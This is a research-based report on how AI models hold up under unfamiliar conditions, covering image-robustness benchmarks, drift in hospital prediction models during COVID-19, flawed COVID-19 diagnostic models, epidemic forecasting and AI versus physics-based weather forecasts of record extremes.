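Some older tests of shifted data are now too familiar to models trained on web-scale data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a large web collection and easily found the noise, blur, weather effects and compression that ImageNet-C had introduced as unfamiliar. Recent models score well on ImageNet-C even when the distortions are strong, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better generalisation and how much from prior exposure. Researchers still use tests from the same period. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, measures natural shift with ImageNetV2 and with older sets of sketches, artistic renditions and difficult photographs.

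Li and colleagues replaced the old distortions with six that are too artificial to be common on the web, such as pasting patches of other images over the object. One large web-trained model sorted 99.8% of clean images correctly into 16 broad categories. Its accuracy ranged from 88.2% on the distortion it handled best to 24.6% on the pasted patches. In the expected-loss formula, the patches raised its error rate from 0.2% to 75.4%, a factor of nearly 380. The factor for ImageNetV2 was 1.6, so the loss on one benchmark is a poor guide to the loss on another.

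People struggled with these images too. Nineteen students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose a category. The best models matched or beat the best student on most of the distortions, although people still did better than every model on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilt the image from bent vertical lines. Only a few years earlier, people had been far ahead on distorted images. Models have now mostly caught up on this task, but both people and models are still much less accurate on unfamiliar images than on clean ones. The result may not apply to experts who have time to think and other information to consult.

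Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have a less consistent record. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, under 133 kinds and strengths of distortion. On a benchmark of general visual questions, most mild distortions lowered accuracy by a point or less, but the worst lowered it by up to 34 points. The visible severity of a distortion was a poor predictor of the accuracy loss. Strong dimming lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a slight blur, like looking through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the image upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded distortions did at full strength.

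Larger models in that experiment were not consistently more robust. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on generated images that gradually became less ordinary. Larger classifiers lost less accuracy, but their higher accuracy on ordinary images explained the advantage. The results showed the same linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

Comparable evidence on language models is thinner. The reversals on online comments came from models no newer than GPT-2 (2019). *RemoteShield* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images of the Earth, reviews studies in which rewording a question changed a model's answer even though the meaning stayed the same. People phrase things differently in a crisis, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that current vision-language benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically. Outsiders also seldom know what data a leading commercial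 model was trained on, so they can't easily show that a test is new to it.

### Errors that spoil the comparison

Leakage of test images into the training data makes a model look more robust than it is. In experiments by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that resembled nothing in its training data and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate in it. A tester can search the training data for near-copies of the test images and report accuracy separately for images with and without them. The test set may also contain images of the wrong type. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that these made up at least 5% of the images in several standard sets, such as ordinary photographs in a set of renditions.

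Harder cases can make the accuracy loss from a shift look larger than it is, because a tester may blame the shift for errors that would have occurred anyway. ImageNetV2 is the classic example. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that shifted test sets in general contain more images that are hard for models to classify, and that this is a major source of the accuracy loss. Mistaken or ambiguous labels, which are likely when staff record outcomes during an emergency, would also lower the score.

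One remedy is to retrain a copy of the model on cases from the new conditions and measure how much accuracy returns. Li and colleagues did this for their six distortions. In the table, "recovered" is the gain from retraining, and "still missing" is the remaining gap to the model's 99.8% accuracy on clean images.

| Distortion | Before retraining | After retraining | Recovered (points) | Still missing (points) |
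|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patches | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 | 19.2 |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 | 6.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 | 10.0 |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 | 2.0 |

In every row, most of the accuracy loss came from unfamiliarity, but with the pasted patches, a loss of over 30 points remained after retraining, probably because the patches hid much of the object. The split between loss from unfamiliarity and remaining loss is approximate, since the retrained model may have learned tricks that work only on these distortions. Estimating the split also requires labelled cases from the new conditions.

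It is also a mistake to compare scores from tests with different numbers of categories. Some of the shifted sets have only 200 categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000, which makes the task easier, so a fair comparison restricts both tests to the same categories. Another mistake is to ignore how well a model may score without using the input. One model that Saxena and colleagues tested answered 90.2% of the questions correctly with the image and 42.0% without it. The most damaging distortion lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, which is about a third of its total accuracy but nearly two thirds of the 48.2 points that the image had contributed.

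Small samples make accuracy loss especially hard to measure in crises. A score of 80% on 100 cases has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a test of that size on one past emergency could easily miss a 5-point loss or show one that isn't real.

### What the line implies for a crisis

Most of the real-world shifts in these benchmarks are mild or moderate. A new hospital stains its slides differently, but the tumours are the same. A satellite image from 2017 still shows roads and fields. The tight linear fit that Miller and colleagues found describes how models compare under a single shift, and each shift has its own line. Fitting the line for a crisis requires labelled cases from that crisis, and an unprecedented crisis has none in advance.

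A tester also cannot safely extend a trend from mild shifts to severe ones. The results of Saxena and colleagues show that a change can do much more or much less harm than its appearance suggests. A test with increasingly strong storms might show a smooth decline in accuracy and still miss the point at which, for example, the sensors fail.

There may also be a selection effect. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on harmful shortcuts. They showed that when those conditions hold, accuracy on the original data should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted data. Most popular benchmarks do show that correlation, so by this argument the shortcuts still work on their shifted data. A crisis may well break the shortcuts,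 as a change in hospital routine could for the kidney-injury model. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest testing on data from events that disturbed the usual patterns, such as a pandemic.

None of this shows that accuracy must collapse in a crisis. The best image models held up about as well as people on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. But high accuracy on ordinary test data, even combined with good results on mildly shifted data, is weak evidence for choosing a model for emergencies. A buyer learns more from the model's accuracy on the most extreme past episode with reliable labels, broken down by type of case and compared with the accuracy of the available alternative.

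## Learning from how models performed in the pandemic

COVID-19 is a good test of how AI systems perform in a crisis outside their training data, because it reached hospitals, shops and public agencies around the world within weeks. Many of them already had models running, so researchers could compare the same model before and during the crisis. Developers also built hundreds of new models for the disease itself, but most of those failed for other reasons.

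### Replaying a crisis on a frozen model

The tester takes the version that was in use before the crisis and freezes all of it, including the alarm threshold and the handling of missing data. They score it on several ordinary periods, because accuracy can drift without any crisis, and then on the crisis period. To find out why the error rate changed, they sort the cases into types and split the change into two sums:

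*E*′ − *E* = Σₓ (*p*′ₓ − *p*ₓ) × *e*ₓ + Σₓ *p*′ₓ × (*e*′ₓ − *e*ₓ)

Here *p*ₓ is the share of cases of type *x*, *e*ₓ is the model's error rate on that type, *E* is its overall error rate, and a prime marks the value during the crisis. The first sum is the effect of changed inputs, and the second is the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. A frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, so its error rate on that input can change only if the outcomes change.

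Suppose a surgical model errs on 2% of planned operations and 10% of emergencies, and emergencies make up 20% of its cases, so its overall error rate is 3.6%. In a crisis, emergencies rise to 40% of cases and the model errs on 15% of them. Its error rate on planned operations stays at 2%, but its overall rate doubles to 7.2%. The change in inputs, here the larger share of emergencies, accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the increase. The changed relation between inputs and outcomes, seen in the higher error rate on emergencies, accounts for the other 2.0. If emergency patients in the crisis are also sicker than earlier ones, those 2.0 points include part of the change in inputs. They also include the effect of any mistakes in recording outcomes.

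### Hospital models already in use

Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, studied an algorithm that estimates a cancer patient's risk of dying within 180 days. A large American cancer centre has used it since January 2019 to prompt clinicians to discuss future care with patients whose risk is at least 10%. Across 237,336 outpatient encounters, the share of high-risk cases that the algorithm missed rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% in June to December 2020. Overall mortality was similar in both periods.

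The algorithm's inputs had changed because patients stayed away. It reads 159 variables from the previous six months of a patient's record, and the share of encounters with no recent blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, encounters without a test had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with one. By those figures, the extra untested encounters would have lowered the average prediction by only about 0.8 percentage points. The share of encounters flagged as high-risk fell much more, from 34.7% to 28.2%. Missing tests may still explain much of that change, because a small drop in predicted risk can push many patients just below a threshold. But some patients probably skipped tests because they were well, and for them a low score was correct.

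The journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient who had the outcome received a higher score than a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hospital that monitored only calibration and overall discrimination could have missed the problem.

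*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to score more than 5 million patients for their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The study took the original formula, which was fitted to 2016 records, and applied it without updating it to 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. It found no significant loss of performance between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, however, only 14.3% of the patients in the top tenth of predicted risk were hospitalised or died within 90 days, down from 18.3% in 2016.

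Many inputs had shifted, especially those that recorded clinic visits, telehealth and hospital stays. But the published rates suggest that they had little to do with the loss. Because the flagged group is always the top tenth of patients,

share of flagged patients with the outcome = share of outcomes caught × frequency of the outcome ÷ 0.10

The score identified about 48% of outcomes in both years, but the frequency of the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. This decline alone would lower the result from about 18% to about 14%. The researchers also retrained the model without the shifted inputs, and its performance fell just as much, which fits this explanation. The AUC was stable, but the score's predicted probabilities had become wrong for the patients at highest risk.

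The pandemic may not be the only cause. The outcome rate had already fallen to 3.1% among patients scored in December 2019, whose follow-up ended in March 2020, when COVID-19 had only just begun to affect most American hospitals.

Models that predicted deaths in hospital after surgery in Munich had a milder and mostly temporary loss of performance. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, tested two kinds of model, a set of decision trees and a neural network. They trained one version of each on operations from before the pandemic and another on data that also included the first wave. The table gives the AUC of each version in each period.

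| Period | Operations | Deaths | Old trees | Old network | Retrained trees | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 – March 2020 | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 | 0.942 | – | – |
| First wave, April – May 2020 | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 | 0.914 | – | – |
| June – September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.747 |
| Second wave, October 2020 – May 2021 | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.942 | 0.912 |
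| June – October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.899 | 0.937 | 0.884 |

The retrained versions have no separate figures for the first two periods, which supplied their training data.

In the first wave, emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases and patients were sicker on average. At a fixed threshold, the old trees flagged 77% of the patients who died, compared with 72% before, and false alarms among survivors rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. Only the rise in false alarms was statistically clear, because the first wave included just 22 deaths.

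The retrained models did worse than the old ones over the summer, and Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early when a change may be temporary. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the researchers also retuned each model's settings, which alone could have changed its behaviour. The summer estimate is also very uncertain, since the retrained trees could have caught anywhere between 19% and 75% of deaths. The researchers' advice to run the old and new models side by side for a while does not depend on why the retrained models did worse.

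Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts but did not measure their accuracy, so their study can only partly separate the causes of the increase in the alert rate. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 patients no longer in the 24 hospitals would have triggered an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day would give a rate of only 14% among the remaining 6,634 patients. The actual rate was 21%, so cancelled operations cannot explain the whole increase. The additional 410 alerts a day reflect a change in the patients or their records. Two weeks later the rate was 23%.

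The University of Michigan's decision to pause its sepsis alerts may have been sensible even if the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts around bacterial infection, and overstretched nurses had less time to act on them. But the study cannot show whether the pause helped or harmed patients.

For some models, the data shifted little or not at all. *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* describes a model of hospital-acquired infection in rehabilitation patients. Its AUC stayed at about 0.708 when the researchers trained it on 2018–2019 data and tested it on 2020–2025 data. Neither its main inputs nor the infection rate had changed significantly. In *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, by contrast, models of patient arrivals trained before the pandemic became considerably less accurate afterwards.

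### Models built for the new disease

Many COVID-19 models that developers built in 2020 failed even though their training data included cases of the disease. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that diagnosed the disease or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Of 319 relevant papers, 61 documented their methods well enough for a detailed review, and none described a model fit for clinical use.

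The problems often came from the data. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison patients from a set of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Other developers used what the reviewers call "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from existing collections and released under a new name. One team tested its model on a supposedly independent dataset that contained images used to train the model. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 29 reported no test on data from another source.

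DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical model to find out what it had learned. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. The model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

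The researchers then tested two explanations for the loss in performance. The first was that the relation between image and label had changed, since the Spanish hospitals had diagnosed patients by laboratory tests and some positive X-rays might show no visible disease. But the loss persisted when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second was that the model had learned to recognise the source of an image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the small markers that show the left or right side of the body between positive and negative images, which made the model's predictions change with the markers.

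That failure appeared under a shift between hospitals, but it was caused by how the training data had been assembled. The same design would have failed for a familiar disease in a year without a pandemic. Even testing on data from other hospitals may not reveal the problem, because some irrelevant cues, such as the patient's position, carry over. As a simple additional check, Roberts and colleagues suggest running the model on X-rays from before the pandemic, since any COVID-19 diagnosis on those images is false.

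Models that used other patient data had similar weaknesses. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a review updated until 2022, covers 606 new or retested models for predicting who would catch the disease or become seriously ill. The reviewers judged 545 of them, or 90%, to be at high risk of bias, most often because the samples were too small. Among the few studies at low risk of bias, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 on a measure similar to the AUC, while tests on outside data gave scores between 0.56 and 0.78. Even in the crisis, a handful of models performed adequately, including the British QCovid and ISARIC4C Deterioration models.

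Changes in the data during the pandemic did cause some failures. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* describes a model trained on blood tests to predict which COVID-19 patients would die. The model did worse when trained on patients up to October 2020 and tested on those from November and December than when patients from all these months were split randomly between training and testing. The random split hid a change that a hospital using the model would have faced.

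### Forecasts at turning points

Epidemic forecasters could update their models every week, so their record shows how well people and models kept up with a crisis as it changed. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from universities, companies and government bodies. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million of these forecasts, in which 24 teams predicted weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. Teams gave ranges that should have contained the actual number 95% of the time. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges contained it less than half the time.

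Misses became more than ten times as common as the forecasters had stated, in the weeks when hospitals most needed to plan. Overall, forecasts that combined several models did better than individual ones. Forecasters also tended to predict too few cases while an outbreak grew and too many while it shrank, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. A model that extends the recent trend will make those errors when the trend changes.

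People sometimes did at least as well as the models. In the same flu evaluation, the only entry whose 95% ranges contained the outcome more than 80% of the time while hospital admissions rose and peaked, between October 2022 and January 2023, relied on human judgement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the entry had too few forecasts to be ranked in the full-season comparison.

Knowledge of causes sometimes helped too. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found turning points very hard to predict, with a rare exception when two models that simulated individual people predicted a fall in Polish cases. The teams behind both models had drawn on their experience of earlier restrictions in Poland. Deaths were easier to forecast because cases and hospital admissions rise first.

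### Learning while the crisis continued

Greece's border-testing system, Eva, did well during the pandemic. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe it in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (2021). Greece could test only a fraction of arriving travellers, who gave details such as their country, age and sex on a form before they came. Eva grouped travellers by those details and estimated each group's infection rate from recent test results. It directed many tests to groups with high estimates but reserved some for groups with little data. From August to November 2020, it found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based only on countries' epidemic statistics.

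Eva received test results within a couple of days, so a wrong estimate did not last long. A developer who wanted to retrain the cancer algorithm on patients seen in March 2020 had to wait until September to learn which had died within 180 days. Eva's exploratory tests also produced evidence about groups that would otherwise have gone untested. Experimenting was acceptable because a single mistake usually meant one missed infection. A system that controls a ventilator or a power line could not learn this way. Eva also started several months into the pandemic, so its success is little evidence of how it would have performed in the first weeks.

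The grocery delivery company Instacart used a model to predict whether an item would be in stock. *Fortune* reported in June 2020 that panic buying had cut the model's accuracy from 93% to 61%. Engineers then trained it on more recent data. Every shopping trip showed whether an item was on the shelf, so the company quickly gathered new cases. The Munich hospital had only 22 deaths to learn from in the first wave, which makes rapid retraining much riskier there.

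### What changed in practice

Work from 2025 and 2026 recommends closer checks on models after deployment, but there is little evidence that hospitals have solved the problem. Kolla and colleagues propose regular audits and recertification, similar to the safety monitoring of medicines. They advise developers to rescale a model's probabilities after small, frequent shifts and to retrain it after large, lasting ones. However, rescaling would not change which veterans are flagged, because the department flags them by how their predicted probabilities rank.

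Epic has since updated its sepsis model. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, but still produced many false alarms. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence some alerts. It also notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without local tests.

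Silencing alerts can also cause staff to miss sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also from 2026, found that the updated model's AUC fell to 0.53 in one regional health system once the researchers accounted for muting. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered an early false alarm, and when staff muted it, they also silenced the later alerts that mattered. The researchers had not adjusted the model to local data, which would probably have improved it. But a hospital that plans to mute alerts during the next surge should first run the model on data from the spring of 2020 with muting switched on, and count the sepsis cases it would have missed.

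## Testing weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Thousands of places break a local record for heat, cold or wind every year, so weather provides far more test cases than the single pandemic hospitals had to learn from. Researchers can also compare AI with strong physics-based models on the same events. In April 2026, a global comparison found that the physics-based forecast was better on record-breaking weather. In October 2026, two teams reported that newer AI systems were better on record heat, and argued that the April result did not show a general failure of AI.

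### How the two kinds of model work

Every forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere based on recent observations. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in small time steps. It has to approximate anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud, but its equations apply to record temperatures as well as ordinary ones.

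Developers train a learned model on decades of past weather data rather than programming these equations into it. The data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The learned model is trained to predict the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, and it forecasts up to ten days ahead by repeatedly using its own prediction as the next input. This method does very well on average scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, outperformed the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

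Either kind of model can produce a single forecast or an ensemble. A single forecast gives one value for each place and time. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, often 50, that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a temperature above 40°C tomorrow, the forecast probability is 20%.

A single forecast from a physics-based model follows one possible course of the weather. GraphCast and similar models, by contrast, are trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this best is the average of all possible outcomes. If the temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, that average is 39°C, even though 39°C may be unlikely. Newer learned ensembles are trained to reproduce the whole range of outcomes instead.

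### Record-breaking weather in 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested single forecasts over all land except Antarctica. For each of 244,450 grid cells and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. Any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days.

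The researchers compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The learned models were mostly more accurate across all weather in 2020. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, which is the time between when a forecast is issued and the time it is for. The gap was widest in the first few days.

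The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated the severity of those that occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record. HRES also tended to underpredict heat and wind records, but by much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation because they interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical laws still apply in record-breaking conditions.

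### Why selecting events by outcome misleads

An ideal forecast can show the same pattern. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent parts, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forecaster knows one part exactly and nothing about the other. The best mean forecast then equals the known part, and on average it is neither too high nor too low.

Now keep only the cases where the outcome was 3, a level that fewer than 2% of outcomes exceed. Both parts vary equally, so on average each contributed half of the total, and the ideal forecast averages 1.5. In general,

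average forecast, given outcome *y* = *y* × (variance of the predictable part ÷ total variance) = *y*/2

For outcomes of 4, the forecast averages 2, so the shortfall has grown from 1.5 to 2, even though the forecaster has made no mistake and its forecasts have no upper limit. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for a fixed state of knowledge, even an ideal mean forecast falls short on outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never shrinks the shortfall.

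Scoring forecasts only when extreme events occur rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a catastrophe every day will do well on the days when one happens, and the false alarms never enter the score.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. GraphCast estimates an average and HRES follows one possible course of the weather, so comparing them mixes up differences in forecast type with differences in quality. The example supports this objection as it applies to the number of records forecast. Outcomes exceed 3 in 1.7% of cases, but the ideal mean forecast does so in only 0.13%. An ideal single run, which adds its own random draw to the predictable part, would exceed 3 as often as real outcomes do.

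The objection is weaker for the size of the errors. When the outcome is 3, the ideal single run also averages 1.5, and its individual errors are larger than those of the mean forecast. So selection can explain why the learned models fell further short as the margin grew, but in this example it does not explain why HRES did better. Zhang and colleagues had also anticipated the dilemma and compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both forecasts predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better.

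### The data used as truth

Part of the answer seems to lie in the data the researchers treated as the truth. Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring learned models against ERA5, which the models had trained on, and HRES against the European centre's own operational analysis. They also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against that analysis. HRES did better there too, but the analysis comes from the same system as HRES.

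Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both sets of data. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of two-day forecasts on the same records, which the researchers identified in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against the operational analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against the operational analysis (m/s) |
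|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat records, HRES was either by far the worst or by far the best model, depending only on which dataset was treated as the truth. The ranking also reversed for cold records. On observed wind records, HRES had the smallest error under every combination of data tested. But when a learned model and HRES had both predicted a wind record, the learned model was closer to ERA5. The evidence that learned models are weak on wind records is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are weak on temperature records, but it is not conclusive.

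The two datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with only 317,268 in both. They consider the operational analysis more reliable because it is newer, uses more observations and has a finer grid, which matters especially in mountains.

In 2020, with each model scored against its usual reference, GraphCast's temperature error rose from 0.98°C over all cases to 1.42°C on heat records, while HRES's rose from 0.96°C to 1.16°C. Both models had a wind error of 0.59 m/s over all cases, which rose on wind records to 1.59 m/s for GraphCast and 1.01 m/s for HRES. Selecting cases by their outcome accounts for some of each increase. But both models were less accurate when the weather was most dangerous, and GraphCast, the learned model, lost much more accuracy than HRES on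 wind.

### Scores that count false alarms

A fair score fixes the threshold before the event and counts every case, including those in which nothing happened. The Brier score does this for the question of whether a record will fall:

1. Take the old record for that place and month as the threshold.
2. Let *p* be the share of ensemble members above it.
3. Let *o* be 1 if the weather broke the record and 0 if it did not.
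4. Calculate (*p* − *o*)² and average it over all places and times. A lower score is better.

Suppose the true chance of breaking a weather record is 20%. A forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.64 if the record is broken and 0.04 if it isn't, for an average of 0.16. An exaggerated forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 either way. The exaggerated forecast therefore looks better if only record-breaking days are counted, but it is worse overall.

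The Brier score ignores how far the weather went beyond the record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score includes this by asking the same yes-or-no question at every level above the record and adding up the squared errors:

score = ∫ from *r* to ∞ of [*P*(*z*) − *o*(*z*)]² d*z*

Here *r* is the old record, *P*(*z*) is the share of members above level *z*, and *o*(*z*) is 1 if the outcome was above *z* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the record is 40°C, four members predict 38, 39, 41 and 42°C, and the temperature reaches 43°C. Between 40 and 41°C, half the members are above the level, so the squared error is 0.25. Between 41 and 42°C, a quarter are, so it is 0.56. Between 42 and 43°C, none are, so it is 1. These add up to a score of 1.81. If the temperature reaches only 38°C, the forecast still scores 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31 for the false alarm raised by the two members above the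 record.

Both October studies use these scores, with a small correction for the number of ensemble members. They report skill, the percentage by which a system's average score is lower than that of the European centre's physics-based ensemble.

### Heat, cold and wind in 2022

Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the European ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the European ensemble predicted, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures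 near the one that occurred.

The raw European ensemble missed 39–45% of records. Weather services routinely correct such output with statistics from past forecasts, and a standard correction cut the share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. However, the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted close to the right number. The share of missed records is calculated only from records that occurred, which is a form of selection by outcome, so predicting too many records can lower it. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%.

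All the ensembles looked worse when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 still had the better Brier score for records, by 10% three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days. But 50–52% of station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the European ensemble. A forecast for a grid cell describes an area tens of kilometres wide, and one station inside it can be hotter than the average. A hospital planning for heat at its own address can expect even the best of these ensembles to miss many local peaks unless someone corrects the forecast for that site.

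Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, at lead times of two to ten days. They measured the depth of each record in units of the typical year-to-year variation of local extremes. Two days ahead, all four systems had better threshold-weighted scores than the European ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. At ten days, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

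For heat, WeatherNext 2's advantage over the European ensemble grew with the margin above the old record, the opposite of what a cap on AI forecasts would suggest. At two units above the record, the advantage was 55–62% for forecasts made two days ahead. But only 28 combinations of grid cell and time were that extreme, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, WeatherNext 2 did 17.9% worse than the European ensemble when the researchers scored its full range of predictions. Its overall gain came from cases without such an extreme record, because the European ensemble predicted these records about eight times as often as they occurred. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it does not show that a system can foresee the worst heat. The researchers also caution that they took the old records from ERA5, which may disadvantage the European ensemble.

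The results for deep cold records are stronger evidence of extrapolation. Two days ahead, all four learned systems were more accurate for the records that actually occurred. WeatherNext 2's average error score was 0.38°C, about half the European ensemble's 0.74°C.

Results for wind were less consistent. Three of the systems beat the European ensemble by 16–19% on wind records two days ahead, while the fourth, a deliberately small model called GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. At ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and one other system were about 5% worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead on wind at every lead time up to ten days and every margin up to two units beyond the record.

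### Withholding the strongest storms from training

Weather that breaks a local record is not necessarily new to a model trained on global data, because similar weather may have occurred elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest storms from a model's training data to test it on events unlike any in that data, from anywhere in the world (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

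Researchers trained the learned weather model FourCastNet from scratch on several versions of the ERA5 weather dataset. One version contained all the data for 1979–2015. From another, they removed every moment when the lowest air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three steps of the hurricane scale. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they made a control version that was equally small but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

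Models trained on strong cyclones predicted most of the strengthening, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Without strong cyclones in the training data, forecast pressures barely went below 980 hectopascals, although Category 5 storms in these data have pressures below 970. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. This would have falsely reassured forecasters, with no sign that the model was operating outside the range of its training data.

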